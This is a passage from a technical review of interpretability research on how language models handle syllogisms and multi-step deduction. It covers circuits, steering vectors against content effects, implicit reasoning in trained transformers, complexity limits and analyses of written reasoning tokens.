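| A–B, C–B | No A are B. All C are B. | 24%, 9%, 8%, 4% |
| B–A, B–C | Some B are A. All B are C. | 84%, 68%, 53%, 22% |
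| B–A, C–B | All B are A. Some C are B. | 68%, 53%, 24% |

Guessing would give 50%, so with the order A–B, C–B the model systematically chooses the wrong letter. The circuit suggests that this happens because the first premise supplies an "A are B" to repeat, but C comes before the second B, so the activation at C can't carry a signal about the repetition. Negation may also contribute, since all four of these forms contain "no" or "not", but the other six forms with a negative average 38%, compared with 11% for these four.

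The circuit was necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model scored at least 60%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit's components matter for syllogisms in general. However, those four forms are all affirmative, and the copying rule answers each correctly. The team also concludes that the mechanism corrects an initial error rather than applying abstract rules of logic. On this evidence, "copying rule" better describes what GPT-2 medium does.

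### Real words and other models

When the arguments use real words, the circuit no longer fully explains the model's performance. Kim and colleagues compared arguments with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal.") and arguments with false premises ("All pilots are people. All people are blond."). Removing the circuit hurt performance on both. Keeping only the circuit restored much of the performance when the premises were true, but not when they were false.

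Kim and colleagues then changed only the subject, such as "men", which shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". With letters, this made no difference on average. With words, the logit difference fell by 0.66, about three times its original size, which would mean the average preference switched to the wrong word. The effect varied widely between arguments. They conclude that heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit, though the subject swap doesn't identify those heads.

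The suppression pattern in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B resembles the one in GPT-2 medium, but in the Qwen models the suppression happens at the last token.

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 12% | 21% |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

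Pythia-1B has the pattern but is still wrong most of the time. Kim and colleagues also picked each model's suppression head by hand, choosing one with a high patching score in a suitable position, which makes a match easier to find. In larger GPT-2 models, more heads contributed, and in more complicated ways. GPT-2 XL was worse with letters and better with words, so the team suspects that world knowledge plays a larger part as models grow.

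### Measuring the content effect

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 possible pairs of premise types and ten sets of related words, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions are true in the real world and half are false, and about 42% of the syllogisms are valid. The models had to answer "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after writing out their reasoning.

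Here are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100.00% | 98.67% |
| Valid | implausible | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid | plausible | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid | implausible | 98.04% | 100.00% |

The content-effect score (CE) averages two gaps in accuracy. One is the advantage that a plausible conclusion gives on valid arguments, and the other is the advantage that an implausible conclusion gives on invalid ones:

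CE = ½ [(A_valid,plausible − A_valid,implausible) + (A_invalid,implausible − A_invalid,plausible)]

For immediate answers, the gaps are 39.08 and 30.54 points, so CE is 0.348. With written reasoning, they are 5.57 and 13.36 points, so CE is 0.095 (the paper's table has 0.096, probably because of rounding). CE would be 1 for a model that judged only by plausibility and 0 for one that ignored it.

When the models answered immediately, their scores ranged from 0.063 to 0.418. Written reasoning lowered this range to between −0.006 and 0.147, although Qwen3-32B's score stayed the same. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) likewise reports significant belief bias in most of the models it covers. Written reasoning also helps outside syllogisms. In *DERELAB* (2026), which tests whether models hold on to earlier conclusions when new evidence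 contradicts them, extended thinking brought Qwen3-32B's bias close to zero on generalisations that allow exceptions.

### Validity and plausibility vectors

To compare how a model represents the two properties, Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked each model whether 1,056 conclusions, shown without premises, were true or false. They saved the activations at the last token before each answer and computed two vectors per layer:

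v_validity = μ_"valid" − μ_"invalid"

v_plausibility = μ_"true" − μ_"false"

Each μ is an average over the items to which the model gave that answer, correct or not. The plausibility vector is therefore a kind of truth direction. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector could reverse nearly all of the model's answers on the corresponding task. The team added these vectors at their natural size, whereas the steering vectors described earlier were oversized.

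The validity and plausibility vectors point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity between the two vectors was 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and the prompt. The team repeated the procedure for two control tasks: deciding whether a word is broader or narrower than another, using the same vocabulary, and deciding whether a request is harmful. The validity vector's similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 with one control vector and −0.12 to −0.17 with the other, so shared words or a two-way choice are not enough to produce the alignment.

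Using the model's own answers could account for some of the alignment. Going by the accuracies above, about 67% of the test arguments that Qwen2.5-32B immediately called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. Subtracting the averages would therefore leave some plausibility in the validity vector even if the model represented the two separately. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with written reasoning the shares were 53% and 49%, and the vectors were still aligned.

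Another possibility is that both vectors contain a general signal for "this is correct". Neither control asks the model to assess correctness, and Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to do so changes its truth direction. A task such as checking spelling or sums would be a closer control. The answer words could also contribute, since "valid" and "true" are both favourable and the vectors work best in late layers, near the output. Having the model answer with an arbitrary letter instead would test this. Such comparisons need caution, because in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) an apparent separation between kinds of reasoning came from the format of the tasks, and steering along it did no better than steering in random directions.

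Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the conflation comes from the training data. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so a model sees few examples that have validity or truth but not both.

### From similarity to bias

If the alignment causes the content effect, models with more closely aligned vectors should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, with separate terms for similarity and for the style of prompt:

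| Predictor of CE | Coefficient | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the vectors | 0.557 | 0.100 to 1.014 | 0.017 |
| Immediate answer instead of written reasoning | 0.188 | 0.158 to 0.219 | < 0.001 |

A 0.1 increase in similarity is associated with an increase of about 0.06 in CE. The relation is real but imprecisely estimated, with a wide interval and 57 data points from only ten models. Removing the written reasoning is associated with a much larger increase in CE, equivalent to that for a rise of about 0.34 in similarity.

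The team next applied each task's vector during the other task, a method called cross-steering. In some late layers, the plausibility vector reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity vector reversed most judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where more than 75% of answers changed. In the tenth model, Qwen3-4B, about half changed.

This shows that moving along the plausibility direction can change a validity judgement. It adds less to the similarity result than it seems to, because the similarity partly implies it. Suppose the two vectors are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Adding the plausibility vector then moves a typical "invalid" activation 60% of the way towards a typical "valid" one, which is past the midpoint. There is no comparison with how often the control vectors would reverse the same judgements.

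### Removing the bias

To debias the model, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged all the activations from each task and subtracted the plausibility average from the validity average. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CE before | CE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62% | 82.21% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
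| Qwen3-14B | 86.54% | 96.70% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Qwen2.5-32B made almost as many errors as before, but they depended less on plausibility. The team chose the layer based on accuracy and CE, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new arguments.

The result for Qwen3-14B looks far better, but its 96.70% is suspicious because the paper's main table of behavioural results gives exactly the same accuracy for this model with written reasoning. The figure belongs in that table, since it is the average of the four accuracies listed there, and the paper has no such breakdown for the steered model. (An appendix gives 98.47% for written reasoning, so those numbers aren't settled either.) The match could be a coincidence, but someone may have copied the number into the wrong table. The reduction in CE to 0.043 is the safer result because it doesn't have this problem.

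### Less bias, same alignment

Written reasoning reduced the content effect significantly across the ten models (p < 0.01), but the alignment between the vectors did not change significantly (p = 0.625). If conflation in the activations causes the bias, it is unclear why the bias almost disappears while the conflation remains.

Similarity measures how far a push along one direction also moves the activation along the other. It doesn't measure how strong the push is. As a simple model, let v be the evidence for validity in the activation, p the signal from plausibility and c the overlap between the directions. The model answers "valid" if v + c·p is above zero. These invented numbers are for an invalid argument with a plausible conclusion:

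| Situation | v | p | c | v + c·p | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | valid |
| Stronger evidence about validity | −4.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | −2.8 | invalid |
| Weaker signal from plausibility | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | invalid |

Either stronger evidence about validity or a weaker plausibility signal corrects the answer while c stays at 0.6. The first has some support. In plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations, "valid" and "invalid" formed tighter groups after written reasoning, with fewer cases near the boundary. The second is also possible, for instance if the model replaces the argument's terms with letters and works with those.

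A different explanation is that the measurement comes too late. With written reasoning, the last token before the answer follows a text that may already contain the verdict. The model could copy that verdict, and the vectors would then describe how it reports a judgement rather than how it reached one. If "valid" and "true" share a general signal for a favourable answer, there is no reason to expect written reasoning to separate them. The model might have conflated validity with plausibility, or avoided doing so, while reaching its verdict at tokens that the team did not examine. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest following the representations through the written text.

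The alignment may also have changed by an amount too small to detect, since a p-value of 0.625 from ten models doesn't show that two conditions are equal. But the regression suggests that the alignment would have to change by 0.34 to explain the benefit of written reasoning, and a small undetected change would be far less than that.

A model can misjudge validity even when the reasoning steps are written out. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a probe distinguished valid from invalid reasoning in given solutions with about 89% accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 50% on solutions that had a correct answer but invalid reasoning, and that the model had accepted as valid. The paper concludes that a correct answer can override the representation of the flawed steps. But the model had misjudged all of these solutions, so the probe may have tracked the model's verdict instead.

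Two experiments would help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could measure how far each activation extends along the plausibility vector before and after the written reasoning, to see whether the signal weakens. They could also stop the last token from attending to the written verdict. If the bias returned, the model must have been relying on that verdict.

### Steering towards the right answer

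Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, also reduced content effects, using a different vector. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes found that information about both validity and plausibility peaked around the third quarter of the layers. They computed the vector there by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct answers, then added it to the model's activations with a strength α between −3 and 3.

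| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

These figures use the best α for each model, which flatters the method. For Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, no strength gave an improvement.

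The scores are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues average two differences: between plausible and implausible arguments, and between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. The second difference also picks up a simple habit of answering "valid". The table compares the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, treating Valentino's differences as absolute values:

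| Behaviour | Bertolazzi's CE | Valentino's CE |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by plausibility alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Always answers "valid" | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answers | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A model that ignores content completely can therefore get the same score on Valentino's measure as one that considers only content. In the steering results, negative values of α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and positive values raised it on invalid ones, so the vector seems to shift the model towards one answer or the other. Some of the reduction in "content effect" may just be the correction of a preference for one answer. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on content effects, also found a measurement problem. The official ranking score was so sensitive on a small test set that it could heavily penalise accurate systems with little bias.

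For the two models that did not respond, Valentino and colleagues set the sign of α according to the argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the current activation with stored activations from arguments labelled valid or invalid, then steers towards the most common label among the most similar ones. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6% for Llama-3.2-3B but stayed at 85.3% for Qwen2.5-3B, though the content effect fell in both.

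K-CAST is in effect a trained classifier that overrides the model's answer. Its success with Llama-3.2-3B suggests that the activations contain information about validity that the model does not fully use in its answer. But the training and test arguments came from the same set of templates, so K-CAST may succeed by matching each test argument to stored examples of the same form and looking up whether that form is valid.

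Valentino and colleagues also tested whether steering transfers to other tasks, using a fixed α on three of the models. On ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems with several premises, steering raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 53.6% to 56.4%, but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%. On Rulebreakers, where formal logic and common sense can give different answers, no model improved. A vector that made models follow the logic of an argument should have helped more consistently on ProntoQA, so these vectors probably change how a model answers syllogisms more than how it reasons.

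## Deduction without written steps: small trained models and theory

Written reasoning made models less biased on syllogisms, which have only two premises. Longer deductions test more clearly when a model needs to write out its steps. Those steps may contribute nothing to the answer if the model can reach the conclusion before it writes anything. Otherwise, the model has to do part of the computation in writing.

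### Forward and backward chaining

Suppose A is true, the question is whether D follows, and there are four rules:

1. A implies B.
2. B implies C.
3. A and C together imply D.
4. B implies E.

*Forward chaining* starts from the facts and applies every rule whose premises are known. *Backward chaining* starts from the statement in question and looks for rules that would establish it.

| Round | Forward chaining | Backward chaining |
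|---|---|---|
| 1 | A gives B | D needs A and C |
| 2 | B gives C and E | A is a fact; C needs B |
| 3 | A and C give D | B needs A, which is a fact |

Both methods take three rounds here, so the proof has a depth of 3. Forward chaining also derives E, which the proof does not use. Backward chaining skips E, but it can run into dead ends when several rules lead to the same conclusion.

A third method merges rules, so "A implies B" and "B implies C" become "A implies C". Merged rules can merge again, and each round can double the number of original rules that one merged rule spans, so a chain of eight single-premise rules takes three rounds. The method works badly when rules have several premises, because the number of merged rules can grow exponentially.

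### Adding layers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers on puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle has up to 30 letters and rules with one to three premises (Horn clauses), and the model must predict whether the queried letter is provable.

The raw puzzles contained cues to the answer, such as provable queries tending to come with more rules, so a model could do fairly well by counting rules. Vompa and Tammet therefore paired puzzles with near-copies that had the opposite answer. They also trained each model both to answer directly and to write out a forward-chaining proof, and blocked attention from the direct answer to the proof.

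The training puzzles had randomly generated rules and proofs up to 6 rounds deep. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with a different, layered structure:

| Layers | Depth up to 6: direct | Depth up to 6: with steps | Depth 7–12: direct | Depth 7–12: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
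| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With enough layers, the models no longer needed written steps for proofs as deep as those in training. Adding attention heads helped less. Increasing the 8-layer model from 4 heads per layer to as many as 16 raised its score to 93.0% at best, below the 16-layer model's score. More layers were also not enough without the joint training. A 16-layer model trained only to answer directly scored 53.9%, close to guessing.

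On these puzzles, models still did better with written steps when proofs were deeper than those in training. A lack of layers can't explain this in the larger models, since 128 layers are more than enough for 12 rounds. These models seem to have learned a method that doesn't extend reliably to deeper proofs. Vompa and Tammet conclude that written steps remain necessary at these depths, but on random puzzles with up to 60 letters and depths of 7 to 12, the 128-layer model scored 88.9% when answering directly and 81.0% with written steps. Longer proofs give a model more chances to write an incorrect step.

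### Proved statements across the puzzle

Vompa and Tammet used a method related to the logit lens to find out how the models reach a direct answer. They rotated activations from earlier layers to line up with those of the last layer, then used them to compute the model's output scores for "provable" and "unprovable". They did this at every token of the puzzle and compared the results with a logic solver's.

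This probe identified provable letters more accurately in deeper models, even though the model only had to answer about one letter. That is consistent with forward chaining, in which the model marks each newly proved letter in place for later layers to use. The clearest evidence would be a mark on a letter like E, which the proof of D doesn't need, but the reported score covers all the letters together.

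Other evidence points to a mixture of methods. In an 8-layer model, the answer to a puzzle with single-premise rules became readable after about log₂(depth) layers, as merging would predict. With three-premise rules, the answer became readable after about as many layers as the proof had rounds, as forward chaining would predict. Neither method explains why, on the layered puzzles, the models needed 48 layers for direct answers to stay within one percentage point of written ones at every depth up to 6. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this gap. They did not alter the activations, so it is also unclear whether the models use the marks the probe finds.

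### Climbing a tree from the goal

An earlier experiment provides better causal evidence, in this case for backward chaining. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to take a shuffled list of the edges in a 16-node tree and output the path from the root to a chosen leaf. The model got 99.7% of 15,000 new trees right. It outputs the path starting from the root, so it has to determine which branch leads to the chosen leaf before it writes the first step.

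It finds out by working upwards:

1. The first layer copies each parent node's identity to the position of its child, so that one position represents the whole edge.
2. The model copies the goal to the last position.
3. In each later layer, a "deduction head" looks for the edge that leads down to the current node and copies the parent.

Five layers of deduction heads can climb five edges of a tree. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height. If the head carries only that node's identity, the swap should make no difference. The model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

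On longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them at the end. Patching those positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges but a large effect on paths of more than five. As a further fallback, the model favours branches that don't end immediately.

Backward chaining suits this task because every node has one parent, so the model never has to choose which node to move up to. Puzzles with several premises per rule don't have that property, which may be one reason Vompa and Tammet's models behave differently. Written steps can also replace the layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a one-layer transformer on a similar task, in which the model writes the path from the goal up to the root and then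 reverses it.

### Learning with written steps

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, compared 12-layer transformers trained with and without written steps. The models learned invented facts about 1,000 entities, such as their heights. They saw every individual fact, but the training questions that combined facts covered only 90% of the entities. These are the results for the other 10%:

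| Task | Answer only | With steps: answer | With steps: intermediate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the highest or lowest of 3 values | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort 3 entities | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Follow 2 relations in a row | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets 2 conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

Following two relations means, for instance, finding Alice's employer and then the city where that company is based. A 12-layer model has room for two lookups in a row, so the jump from 0% to 100% with written steps more likely came from a change in what the model learned. Pengmei and colleagues instead take it as a sign that steps expand what a transformer can express. Steps didn't help in the last task, where the model usually listed the right candidates for each condition but failed to pick the one that appeared in both lists.

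Partway through training, models often wrote wrong steps followed by a right answer. Pengmei and colleagues measured this gap as the share of outputs with a right answer minus the share with both right steps and a right answer. On comparison and sorting tasks, the gap began near zero, widened and then closed. It was larger and closed later when there were more entities. They interpret this pattern as a temporary phase in which the model has found a shortcut to the answer and doesn't rely on its steps.

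The measure can't establish that. Suppose the true heights are Alice 65, Bob 72 and Chloe 68, and the model writes 64 for Alice. Its steps are wrong, but Bob is still the tallest, and the model may have worked that out from the numbers it wrote. In sorting, partly right answers earn partial credit in the first share but none in the second, which by itself creates a gap. A better test would change a written value and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

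### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theorists treat one pass through a transformer as a circuit, a network of simple gates such as "and", "or" and "not". A longer text makes the circuit wider, because the model processes more positions, but not deeper, because the number of layers is fixed. Each token the model writes starts a new pass that can build on earlier ones, which makes the overall computation deeper.

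A transformer whose numbers have about log n bits of precision for a text of length n can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in this class.

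In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much different numbers of written steps add to what a transformer can compute. Their results involve four larger classes, NC¹, L, NL and P, each of which contains the one before. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

| Written steps | Proved outright | Needs an assumption |
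|---|---|---|
| None | The model stays within TC⁰ | It can't simulate every finite-state machine (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) or solve every Horn-clause puzzle (TC⁰ ≠ P) |
| About log n | The model stays within L | It can't always tell whether a directed graph has a path between two nodes (L ≠ NL) |
| About n | Transformers can simulate every finite-state machine | This is more than they can do without steps (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹) |
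| Polynomial in n | Transformers can solve exactly the problems in P | This is more than they can do without steps (TC⁰ ≠ P) |

The positive results use an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which would imply TC⁰ ≠ P, was still an open conjecture in August 2026. Assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve (Computational Complexity blog, 28 October 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal don't rely on that hypothesis. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a November proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. That proof confirms that two classes differ, so it doesn't undermine the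 table either. The three assumptions in the table remain unrefuted conjectures.

Some limits don't depend on unproven assumptions. If precision stays fixed as the text grows, a circuit without majority gates can compute one pass of a transformer. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits can't always tell whether a long list of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose a text says that A is true, and that each later statement has either the same truth value as the one before it or the opposite value. The truth of the last statement depends on whether the number of opposites is odd or even, so a transformer with fixed precision couldn't always work it out in one pass for long chains.

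### Accuracy when the steps are missing

A model that can't solve every instance of a problem might still solve most of them, so He, Fan and colleagues (2026) consider average accuracy in *Ceiling of a Task*. They prove that a transformer whose written steps are replaced with text that doesn't depend on them, such as filler, can't be more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit.

In their main test, a model combines a sequence of rotations from a set of 60 and names the result. They put the best possible accuracy without written steps at 1 in 60 for long sequences, the same as guessing. This figure depends on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because the problem is as hard as any in NC¹.

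Small transformers behaved much as predicted. With written steps, four-layer models were always right on sequences of up to 128 rotations. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the steps, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without steps could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. These models tracked far more than one rotation per layer, so the one edge per layer that Brinkmann's model climbs is not a general limit. Rotations can be combined in groups, much as rules can be merged.

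The theory does not explain why models that wrote only some of the intermediate results did no better than guessing, since a four-layer model can combine many rotations in one pass. These models must have failed to learn the shorter method in training.

### From toy models to large ones

The upper limits hold for any weights, so they also apply to large pretrained models under the same assumptions about precision. But the limits describe what happens as problems grow without bound, and large models can fail much sooner. Vompa and Tammet gave their puzzles to open models with about 30 billion parameters. On the layered puzzles, answers without written steps were no better than chance from a depth of 2. With written steps, Qwen3-30B was over 90% accurate. These models have dozens of layers, so they failed because of what they had learned, not because they had too few layers.

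The rotation problem gives a similar result. Without written steps, Qwen3 models scored at most 3%, even on sequences of length four. They did just as badly on two easier versions that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. He et al. say the low scores agree with their theory, but the theory can't explain the failure on the easier versions.

It is less clear whether the algorithms carry over to ordinary language models. Vompa and Tammet labelled each token as a fact, premise or conclusion, and let every part of the puzzle attend to every other part. In an ordinary language model, a rule can't attend to a fact that comes later in the text, so the model can't mark proved statements in place in the same way. Brinkmann's model used different tokens for a node as a parent and as a child. The circuit that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma and Mistral also runs from the question back to a rule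 and then a fact, but it covers only a single inference. Their three-layer models organised the computation differently again.

When a deduction is too long for one forward pass, the written text must carry information that the answer depends on. He and colleagues note that nothing in the theory requires that text to be readable or faithful. The model may have the answer to a shorter deduction before it starts to write, and newer models can do more of this unwritten reasoning.

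## Connectives and steps in the reasoning that models write

Most of the experiments so far gave a model a finished text and looked at the next word or two. Reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer, using "so", "wait" and "therefore" throughout. Studies of this writing mainly use small open models that developers "distilled" from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, by training them on its written solutions.

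### Arguments as paths through the activations

In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the activations of six models through step-by-step arguments. This is a different team from the one that compared "indeed" with "not". The models only read the arguments, which GPT-5 had written. GPT-5 first wrote 30 logical structures in symbols, each 8 to 16 steps long, then put each into words for 20 topics in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. One structure opens with the rule "A implies B". In the weather version, this becomes "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop". In the finance version, it becomes a rule about whether a company can pay its interest.

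For each step t, the team averaged the last layer's activations over the tokens in that step to get a position, y(t). The first difference, which they call velocity, is the change from one step to the next:

v(t) = y(t) − y(t−1)

An ordinary second difference would be v(t+1) − v(t). The team used curvature instead, a single number for how sharply the path bends:

curvature(t) = 2 sin θ / |y(t+1) − y(t−1)|

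Here θ is the angle between v(t) and v(t+1). The table shows the average similarity between texts that shared a logical structure, a topic or a language.

| Model | Measure | Same structure | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| | Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| | Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B | Position | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
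| | Velocity | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| | Curvature | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, steps shuffled | Position | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| | Velocity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Curvature | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The positions of the model's representations of reasoning steps depend mostly on language, and within a language they cluster by topic. The changes in position between steps depend more on logical structure. Figures for the other four models were similar. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have learned logical structure beyond the surface form of the text.

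Shared templates could produce the same result. All the texts built on one structure have the same kinds of sentence in the same order. The published example has three "if ... then" rules, two statements of fact, and four conclusions that cite their premises with phrases like "From [1] and [5]". The bracketed numbers are the same in every language. Moving from a long conditional to a short statement of fact may shift the activations in much the same way whether the topic is rain or bonds, even if the model doesn't represent what follows from what.

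The shuffle test can't rule this out. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the logical order and the order of sentence types, so velocity and curvature should stop matching under either explanation. A stricter test would keep the template and change the logic. For example, it could compare inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A", which is valid, with inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B", which is invalid. If the paths still differed between valid and invalid arguments across many topics, connectives and sentence types could not explain the difference.

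### What a written "therefore" might do

In an example from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, an R1-distilled model works out how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It converts the number to decimal, 419,430, and notes that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. "Therefore", it writes, the base-2 logarithm is between 18 and 19. There are three separate claims one could make about that word:

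- It marks a point of choice, where the model could have continued in several ways.
- It changes what follows, so the solution would have gone differently without it.
- It reports a derivation, meaning that the model got the statement about the logarithm from the statement about powers of 2.

A connective can do one of these things without the others. For instance, "therefore" might make the model state a conclusion next, even if the model had reached that conclusion before it wrote the premise.

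### Uncertainty before connectives

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured how uncertain Qwen3-8B was before each token of its solutions to competition mathematics problems. If p_j is the probability of token j, the uncertainty, or *entropy*, is:

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. In a sample of over a million tokens, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "since", "because", and words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose". Word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. The team calls the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*.

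Entropy can be high even where the choice of word doesn't affect the reasoning. If a model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 50% each, the entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, which is just above the cut-off.

Wang and colleagues did test whether these positions matter. Making the model's choices less random at high-entropy positions hurt its scores much more than doing so elsewhere. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely. In one version they updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

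| Model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

Training on only the other 80% made the 8B model substantially worse. These results show that the choices at uncertain positions affect the answer. They aren't specific to connectives, because the team selected tokens by entropy, and the highest-entropy fifth includes many other words. In the 14B model, about 87% of the high-entropy positions were the same before and after training, so reinforcement learning mostly adjusted choices the model was already uncertain about.

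In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the activation at each token a model wrote and estimated how much information it shared with the model's activation for the correct answer. This *mutual information* was mostly low and steady, with sudden peaks at 0.5% to 5% of tokens, depending on the model. When they converted the activations at the peaks into words, the most common included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore".

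Qian and colleagues connect the peaks to accuracy through a theorem that a model can make fewer errors if its activations together carry more information about the answer. But the theorem counts only the new information at each token, while the peaks also include any information that earlier activations already carried. A peak before "therefore" does not necessarily mean, then, that the model has just worked something out. The measured texts were also only about 500 tokens long, while the full solutions in *Thought Anchors* average about 4,200.

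### Resampling a sentence

To find out whether a sentence changes what follows, researchers can remove it and let the model continue. Bogdan and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model on ten hard mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started again from just before it. A sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

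importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The comparison uses only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning, since swapping in a paraphrase would give little evidence of whether the original mattered.

Sentences that set out a plan, express doubt or go back on an earlier step affected the answer more than sentences that recall a fact or do a calculation. The same ranking appeared in an R1-distilled Llama model. Planning and doubting sentences were also more likely to change meaning when the model generated them again, which is better evidence of a real choice than entropy is. But a regenerated doubting sentence usually still expressed doubt, so the target of the doubt often seems to be settled at that point, and less often whether there is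 any doubt.

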